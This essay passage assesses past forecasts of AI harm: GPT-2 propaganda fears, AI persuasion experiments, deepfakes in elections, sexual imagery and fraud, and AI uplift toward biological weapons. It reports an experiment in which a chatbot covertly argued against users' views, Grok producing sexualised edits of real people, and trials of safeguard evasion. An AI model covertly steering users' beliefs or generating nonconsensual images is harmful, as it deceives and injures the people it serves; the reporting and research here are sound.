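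Propagandists adopted the technology. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models for tasks such as writing posts and comments. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. A year later researchers at Clemson University showed that a website with ties to Russia had published more disinformation after it began using AI, and that its articles had remained as persuasive as before. That increase in volume is part of the uplift people feared in 2019. Some covert operations now reportedly also use AI to hold conversations with members of the public.

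### What persuasion experiments have found

The evidence on changed beliefs looks most different from 2019 in studies of conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a non-political chat, AI moved them about 13 points. Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved them 8.3 points, and professional canvassers 6.9. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to charity by about 21 pence out of a possible pound, while canvassers raised them by 7.

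The advantage seems to come from volume. AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

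All of this assumes that people will sit through the conversation, which typically took 14 minutes in these experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that users hadn't asked for. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

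The open conversation moved support for a specific basic-income proposal by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a finer three-question scale did show a small effect. The main obstacle was that many users never encountered the subject. Only a third of the group had encountered it after five weeks, and 40% still never did after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, though, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. A passing remark apparently persuades much less than a debate. Users also noticed the persuasion, and they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

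Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a company secretly steers its own chatbot, and they paid people to use it at least ten times a week. An outside propagandist could not count on such regular use. But the researchers deliberately kept their instructions to the chatbot restrained, and they did not train a model specifically to persuade. They also note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

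### Publicity or rehearsal

Many researchers were scornful in February 2019, and Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science while treating an active field as its own discovery. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the affair a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, because withholding the model inflated its reputation and stopped anyone from checking the results. OpenAI itself recorded a drawback of the press attention, which it thought had prompted people on the forums to talk about misuse.

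GPT-2 was a real advance, so the charge of pure hype goes too far. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled that in late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single plausible sentence. He was shocked when he read GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

Gokaslan and colleagues objected on more practical grounds that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so withholding them made detection harder. OpenAI later weakened this argument by showing that detectors built on RoBERTa, a model that analyses text but does not generate it, beat detectors of equal capacity built on GPT-2. Researchers needed samples of GPT-2's output to train such a detector, and OpenAI had published samples from all four model sizes in May.

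Defenders of the decision could point out that it did little harm. The delay lasted nine months, OpenAI stated its doubts and set a date for review, and the partnerships produced a model-sharing agreement that other laboratories could copy. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that AI research could only continue safely if developers considered misuse before releasing models. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, thought staged release did little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

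The staged release had mixed results as a precedent. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model, only through its own servers, which let it cut off abusive users. Much of the industry turned to testing models and adding safeguards before release, until Anthropic withheld a model in 2026 because of its hacking ability. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how staging can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator only on hosted servers, and the model leaked 12 days later. Willison reports that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, looked back at GPT-2 in 2024 and warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy.

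### False, early or about later models

The claim was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and there is little public evidence that a serious propaganda or spam campaign used it. The nine-month delay before the full release can't explain why so little evidence has appeared in the years since.

But the announcement also referred to "large language models" in general, and its warning about them was early. Cheap text in bulk came nearly four years later, and documented use by propagandists followed soon after. It is still unclear whether machine-written propaganda changes many people's beliefs. GPT-2's news stories hardly persuaded readers. Experiments now show that AI can persuade people, but mainly in long conversations they have agreed to. The 2019 announcement listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the expected benefits.

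The measure was the weakest part of the claim. OpenAI couldn't use a credibility score of 6.91 to estimate how much labour GPT-2 would save a propagandist or how many people would see its output. Both figures would probably have been low.

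## Predicting which harm will come: deepfake warnings

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording, made with machine learning, in which a real person appears to do or say something they didn't. According to Scientific American, the word comes from a Reddit account called Deepfakes, whose owner posted face-swapped pornographic videos in late 2017. By summer 2018, American lawyers and politicians were warning mainly about elections and national security, though they also mentioned nearly every other harm that followed, including sexual images and fraud. They gave the most attention to election harm, but researchers have since found the least evidence for it.

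### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

*Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), gave the fullest early account. They argued that fakes were becoming more realistic and harder to detect, and that the technology would soon reach people with little skill. They expected individuals to suffer blackmail and fake pornography. The harms they listed for society included manipulated elections, damage to national security and eroded trust in institutions.

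Chesney and Citron also described what they called the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that anyone can fake a video, someone caught on a genuine recording, such as a politician, can more plausibly call it fake and may escape responsibility for what they did. Nobody has to make a deepfake for this to happen, and publicity about deepfakes makes it easier.

In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes in influence campaigns. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes that June. Its chairman, Adam Schiff, urged social media companies to write their policies at once, before deepfakes could pollute the 2020 election. Citron testified about Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose face someone had put into a pornographic video in 2018 to silence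 her.

Many experts thought a political deepfake was close. In an article carried by the Valley News, Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, said "We are outgunned" and estimated that 100 people were working on making such videos for every one working on detecting them. The article also describes a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, that had just spread online. Someone had distorted a real recording, without using machine learning, so that her speech sounded slurred. The video drew more than 3 million views.

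### A bet with a deadline

In June 2018, a group of researchers bet on whether, by the end of the year, a political deepfake would get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. The "yes" side would win Manhattan cocktails and the "no" side tropical tiki drinks, according to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). That report describes the bet as being about the US midterms, but Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), quoting Wired, says a campaign anywhere in the world would count. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet on "yes".

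No deepfake appears to have met either version of the terms in 2018, so the people who bet "no" should have won their drinks. A narrower question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, also resolved as "no". The 81 people who answered it had put the chance at 20%, which gives a Brier score of 0.04. The usual prediction at the time, that a decisive fake was "only a matter of time", can't be scored because it set no deadline.

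The bet was more specific than most claims of danger because it set a measure and a date. But it measured audience size, and a video can reach 2 million people without changing a vote. The bet also covered only deepfakes. The distorted Pelosi video passed 2 million views the next year but would not have counted, because it was an ordinary edit.

### Counting deepfakes in the elections of 2024

Dozens of countries voted in 2024, and in January the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, later checked what AI had been used for. The two Princeton computer scientists sorted all 78 cases in Wired magazine's worldwide database by whether anyone had meant to deceive. For each deceptive case, they estimated what similar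 content would have cost without AI.

Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. Some were parodies or chatbot errors. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams using politicians' faces, which leaves 35 political deceptions in a year of elections. Every deceptive item could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. One did use a hired actor, and the database had wrongly listed it as AI.

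Two other counts had similar results. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content in that summer's European campaigns, 16 of them in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, catalogued roughly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US election and found that about 6% involved generative AI. Cheap fakes, made by ordinary means such as cutting, slowing or miscaptioning real footage, appeared seven times as often. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

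The cost estimates are the most useful part of Kapoor and Narayanan's study, and the easiest to dispute. They compare the cost of a single fake made with AI to that of one made without it, which leaves out AI's advantage in speed and volume. Kapoor and Narayanan had also publicly predicted that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, so they were partly testing their own forecast. In the study's favor, they did not choose the cases, and a German Marshall Fund list that started earlier has only 133 cases.

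AI companies' limits on political images may have prevented some fakes, but they can't explain why the existing ones had so little visible effect. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of US candidates in the month before the election, though many of those requests were probably harmless. Image generators without such limits were free to download, and nobody had restricted video editing.

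### Slovakia and New Hampshire

Two recordings are harder to dismiss. An audio clip circulated two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. He and the journalist said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The clip appeared during the campaign silence required by law before the vote, when parties and broadcasters could do little to respond. The polls had been close, and Šimečka's party came second.

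His party lost by about five percentage points, 18% to 23%. If the clip decided the result by moving voters directly to the winner, about one voter in 40 must have switched. That would be a large effect for one recording, though people staying home or choosing smaller parties could also have contributed to the gap. No one measured opinion before and after among people who had heard the clip, so its effect is unknown. The case does show that someone could carry out the attack that experts had described, with the timing they had feared.

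In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under robocall rules that applied with or without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it could only work on people who believed the president was calling them.

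Both fakes were audio, while the bet and most of the early warnings were about video. Fake audio has fewer errors for people to notice than fake video, and voice cloning had become cheap. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites a Financial Times investigation that found voice-cloning tools aimed at elections in India, Britain, Nigeria, Sudan and Ethiopia.

Cases like these show the limits of counting fakes. A list contains only the fakes that journalists or researchers noticed, so it will miss one that is convincing or stays in private messages. It also gives a joke the same weight as a clip heard by half a country. A fake that moved the vote by a tenth of a percentage point could decide a very close election, and a study of this kind would not detect it.

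Lists of fakes also miss the liar's dividend, where people dismiss real recordings as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd meeting Kamala Harris at an airport was AI-generated. A more serious case began around New Year 2019, when Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared stiff in a video after a long illness. Opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream* includes Gabon among that year's deepfake scandals, but nobody has shown that the video was fake. Bongo's absence had already raised doubts about his health, so it is hard to say how much suspicion of the video contributed to the coup attempt.

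The best experiments on the liar's dividend partly confirm it. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but generally not among those who had watched it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer, so video may now offer less protection against such claims.

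### The midterms of November 2026

American campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI advertising in the 2024 cycle, compared with over $137 million by late October 2026, according to Wesleyan University figures cited by Shuham (2026) in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. The final figure was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

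Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes how such figures are compiled. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and had their own staff look for signs of AI. By early September they had found 164 ads, 69% of them without a disclaimer. The $187 million total is an undercount, since no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI and many uses leave no visible trace. It also includes both deepfakes and ads in which AI only produced or improved some of the pictures, so it is not the amount spent on deception.

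Some of the ads were deceptive. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that in Texas a conservative non-profit group used AI in ads that distorted the words and positions of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. Talarico answered with an ad in which he walked among television sets playing the attacks, and he labelled another of his ads "Made by humans, not AI". He won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year.

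In October, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) was still warning of the danger to the midterms. After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had failed. Democrats did better than the polls had predicted and took both chambers of Congress, which fits that verdict. But a party can lose badly and still have gained a few votes from its advertising. The ads may also have backfired, as Talarico hoped. A large effect would be surprising, because ordinary political ads have very small ones. Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign and found that they moved people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point on average.

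The midterms are a better test of the warning than 2024 was, because campaigns used AI heavily and few rules stopped them. But they used it openly, in paid advertising for known candidates and causes, whereas the early warnings were more about an anonymous saboteur releasing a fake scandal just before a vote.

False rumours about the election did spread, mostly based on real material. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes thousands of accounts that shared reports of actual power cuts and faulty machines, then claimed that the vote totals were statistically implausible. The rumours faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the result.

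Commentators have since put more weight on the loss of trust. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might lie there, and Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, had reported the same worry in September. Chesney and Citron predicted this harm in 2018, so it is not an excuse invented after the event. It is much harder to test, though, because Americans' trust in the media and government was falling long before deepfakes. Voters also have little help checking suspicious clips. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced it themselves.

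### Sexual images

While experts waited for a political deepfake, people were making pornographic ones in large numbers. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection software, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, nearly twice as many as seven months earlier. It classed 96% as pornography made without the subject's consent, mostly with the faces of famous women. The exact share depends on where the company looked, and deepfakes are easy to count on dedicated pornography sites, but an earlier Deeptrace estimate also found that most were pornographic, over 8,000 out of about 10,000. BBC Science Focus' *Deepfakes* cites that earlier estimate and, in the next sentence, says experts expected a fake that would change an election.

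Making such a video in 2019 took some technical skill and many pictures of the victim, which partly explains why the targets were celebrities. Later apps needed only one photograph. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, some as young as 11, learned that boys they knew had used an app to turn photographs of them into nudes. A juvenile court later put 15 boys on probation. In 2024 prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged two boys with making hundreds of such images of about 60 girls, most of them from the boys' own school. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, surveyed American high-school students that year, and 15% said they knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Several students can know of the same case, so the figure reflects how many schools have had a case more than how many victims there are.

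The largest known episode took place at the turn of 2026 on the social network X. Users found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs posted there to show women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and would publish the result as a reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had produced about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and could not tell how many showed real people who hadn't agreed. Even if most did not, the rest would far outnumber everything Deeptrace found in 2019.

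Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. X first limited image requests to paying users, then said it had blocked such edits of real people, but Reuters journalists were still able to obtain them weeks later. Grok's case was easier to control than most because one company ran both the model and the network that spread its pictures. The apps used in schools have many operators, who can move to a new web address after a shutdown.

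### Cloned voices and faces in fraud

Fraud also came early. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred about $243,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, down to the accent. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream* lists the case among the year's main events. The evidence that the voice was computer-generated came from the company's insurer, and nobody published a recording, so the caller may have been a talented mimic.

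A 2024 case is clearer, and the loss was a hundred times larger. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes. Reassured, he made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

Official statistics were slow to separate such cases from other fraud. The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 counted more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. Nobody has a reliable total for cloned voices and faces alone. The FBI's figures cover every use of AI, including written messages and fake investment sites, and they depend on victims knowing what deceived them. Some may never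 realise that a voice was cloned, while others may blame AI for an ordinary impostor.

### Who saw this coming

The warnings about these harms were early, public and correct. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on the Reddit account in December 2017 and treated it from the start as a threat to ordinary women. ABC's *'Deep fakes'* (2018), an Australian report, began with the words "It always starts with porn" and compared pornography to a canary in a coal mine. Citron had studied online abuse of women for years before she wrote about deepfakes, and she told Congress about Ayyub's case.

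Some states acted against election deepfakes before sexual ones. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deceptive deepfake shortly before an election, but didn't outlaw sexual deepfakes until 2023. Virginia addressed sexual deepfakes first, extending its law on sexual images to cover them in 2019. Congress passed its first major law against deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. It gives platforms 48 hours after a complaint to remove sexual images published without consent.

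The warnings probably focused on elections partly because of who was listening. The House Intelligence Committee held the 2019 hearing three years after Russia had interfered in a presidential election, and its members were looking for the next attack of that kind. An election also has a date and a single result that everybody watches. Sexual deepfakes harm one person at a time, and many victims have good reason not to publicise what happened. Deepfake pornography was already doing serious harm to thousands of women in 2018, but it was easy to see it as a symptom of an immature technology whose serious use would come later.

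### Demand, distribution and the cheaper alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan give two reasons for the weak effect on elections. First, AI makes a lie easier to produce but doesn't make it easier to get people to see it. Second, people mostly seek out claims that fit what they already believe and accept crude evidence for them, so a better fake adds little, while opponents are hard to convince with any fake. Both arguments also apply well to the harms that grew.

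| | Election lie | Sexual image | Fraudulent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to believe it? | Many voters | Nobody | One employee or relative |
| How does it reach them? | News, social media or paid ads | A group chat or website | A phone or video call |
| What was the older method? | Edited or miscaptioned footage | Photo editing by hand | Email, or a stranger's voice |
| What did deepfakes add? | Little | Speed, and no need for skill | A familiar voice or face |

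A sexual image can humiliate its subject even when only thirty classmates see it and they all know it is fake, so better detection would not remove the harm. A fraudulent caller has to convince one person for a few minutes, and the money arrives the same day. Criminals were already impersonating bosses by email, which cost businesses that reported to the FBI $2.77 billion in 2024. The standard advice was to confirm unusual requests by phone or video, but cloned voices and faces defeat that check.

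Anyone could have paid a skilled editor a few hundred dollars for a fake nude in 2010, so a forecaster who looked only at the price of one image might have expected deepfakes to change nothing there either. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a political campaign, but for a 14-year-old boy, the money and the need to ask an adult stranger were barriers, and a free app removed them. Uplift therefore depends on who is using the tool. Schoolchildren gained a lot from deepfakes, while propagandists gained little because they already had editors and actors.

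This explanation is partly hindsight, although Kapoor and Narayanan made the argument about distribution before the 2024 elections, and the 2026 midterms have so far fitted it. They say the argument about demand applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are about equally good at reaching voters and each side already has all the misinformation it wants. A convincing fake could matter more where one party controls most of the media or voters know little about the candidates.

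## Predicting when harm will come: AI and biological weapons

Unlike most claims of danger, some warnings that AI will help people make biological weapons came with dates. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a timeframe of two to three years in testimony to the US Senate, and that period ended in July 2026. Other forecasters predicted when AI models would gain particular abilities, such as matching expert virologists on a test. Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm need to be checked separately, because a model may be able to help with a weapon years before anyone uses it that way, if anyone ever does.

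### What Amodei told the Senate

Anthropic spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether AI models could supply the specialised knowledge that a biological attack requires and that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that the models of the time could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that models would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

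This was a forecast of capability. Amodei added that such models could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale attack, but he did not predict an attack and gave no probability. He offered to brief senators on the details in private. That was sensible given the subject, but it means outsiders can't check which pieces were missing in 2023 or whether a later model supplied them.

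The date came from extrapolating the growth of AI. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that training methods were becoming twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. Estimating how much that growth would increase AI's ability to help with a weapon required a further judgement.

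The claim lost its qualifications as it spread, much as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 had. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken passage that lacks the condition about guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave the period as "as little as two years".

### A test result that came five years early

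For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

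The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, and 57 virologists helped write it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most participants in the study did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of their answers, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group that helped build the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

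The experts' forecast was off by at least five years, although most of them had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But that forecast was about the date of a test score. The risk estimates are for 2028, so nobody can check them yet.

### Novices in a laboratory

Passing the test matters for security only if a model that passes can also help people do the work. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of such help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked without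 human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

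On partial progress, however, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the results are decent evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

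Seventy-seven forecasters predicted the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median forecasts with the actual results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
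| Forecast by 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Forecast by all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts had predicted slower progress on the test than occurred, and they then overestimated how well the novices would do. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, although the groups are too small to rank firmly.

The same forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even 0.3% is surprisingly low, because AI had by then matched the top virologists, and the median expert in the earlier study had said that this would put the risk at 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people and defined the disaster slightly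 differently, so the gap between them does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that a test result can look more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has happened.

### The same question on a computer

AI made a much larger difference to work that people could do at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use several AI models. On the virology test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while virologists without AI scored 22%.

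Across all the problems, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper reports that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written problems, a few participants came across some of the questions online, and everyone knew which group they were in. None of this is likely to explain such a large gap.

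Novices have the most to learn from AI, but trained biologists need less help to become dangerous. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. Plans written with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those written with only the internet. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Apparently, no published trial has tested what experts can do with AI in a laboratory.

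### Why a high score need not mean a finished experiment

Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice at a laboratory bench may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

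A virology test also scores each question separately, while an experiment can fail at any step. If a project has ten steps and a novice gets each right 80% of the time, all ten succeed only about 11% of the time. That rises to 35% at 90% per step, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. The odds are better in real projects, since people can notice a mistake and try again, as participants in the trial could. But because failures can compound across steps, a model can help at nearly every step and make no visible difference to the final result. For the same reason, a modest improvement in reliability could suddenly make a large difference.

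Many researchers attribute the trial's result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire through laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also part of the problem. They reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for a step that required choosing materials on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 29 of them had gone on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

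*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support. More than half of the internet-only group managed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. However, very few people finished everything, and Active Site had supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

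### Trials of models that have since been replaced

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher helped lead the trial. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the results of such a trial will nearly always describe models that people have stopped using.

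The delay matters more when developers can fix the causes of failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. That is a reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, although correct answers to old questions don't show that novices would finish the work. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

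A low starting score can be badly misleading, as it was in mathematics. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* An official who saw the first score and planned to check again in two years would have missed the entire rise.

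Laboratory work may not improve as quickly. A computer can check many mathematical answers at once, while an experiment takes days and somebody has to carry it out. Models' advice about experiments, which was one of the things that failed in 2025, is closer to mathematics in this respect.

Written tests are quick enough to keep up with new models, but many have become too easy to be useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. Models' recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks, which are also thought to matter most for real risks.

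### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this "a precautionary decision". It had not established that the model was dangerous but could no longer rule that out. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

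Both companies had lost their easiest way of showing that a model was safe. As long as models did worse than experts on biology tests, a company could reasonably conclude that they would not be much help with a weapon. Once models did better than experts, the tests could not settle the question either way. The companies' own trials were small. In Anthropic's trial, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, but Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had only 8 to 10 participants.

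Neither company had predicted that its model would cause harm, so later evidence that the model was harmless would not by itself make the decision wrong. The decision is better judged by whether the evidence was inconclusive in mid-2025. It seems to have been, because independent forecasters asked later that year still expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate.

The laboratory trial also helps with the preparedness paradox, the difficulty of telling whether a precaution worked or was never needed. Participants used Opus 4 with its filters switched off, much as engineers before 2000 tested unrepaired computers by setting their clocks forward. The participants gained little, so Anthropic's precaution probably came before novices could have done much with the unprotected model. The trial did not include ChatGPT agent, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's decision.

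Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says in retrospect that Opus 4 was "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. But the safeguards from the 2025 decision were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so this does not quite settle whether that decision was right.

METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because filters take months to develop and get better with use. The main drawback is that the filters refuse some questions from legitimate scientists. It is less clear whether the safeguards of the time would have stopped anyone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having difficulty getting past them. However, some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and only 11% of participants used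 Opus 4.

### What is known after three years

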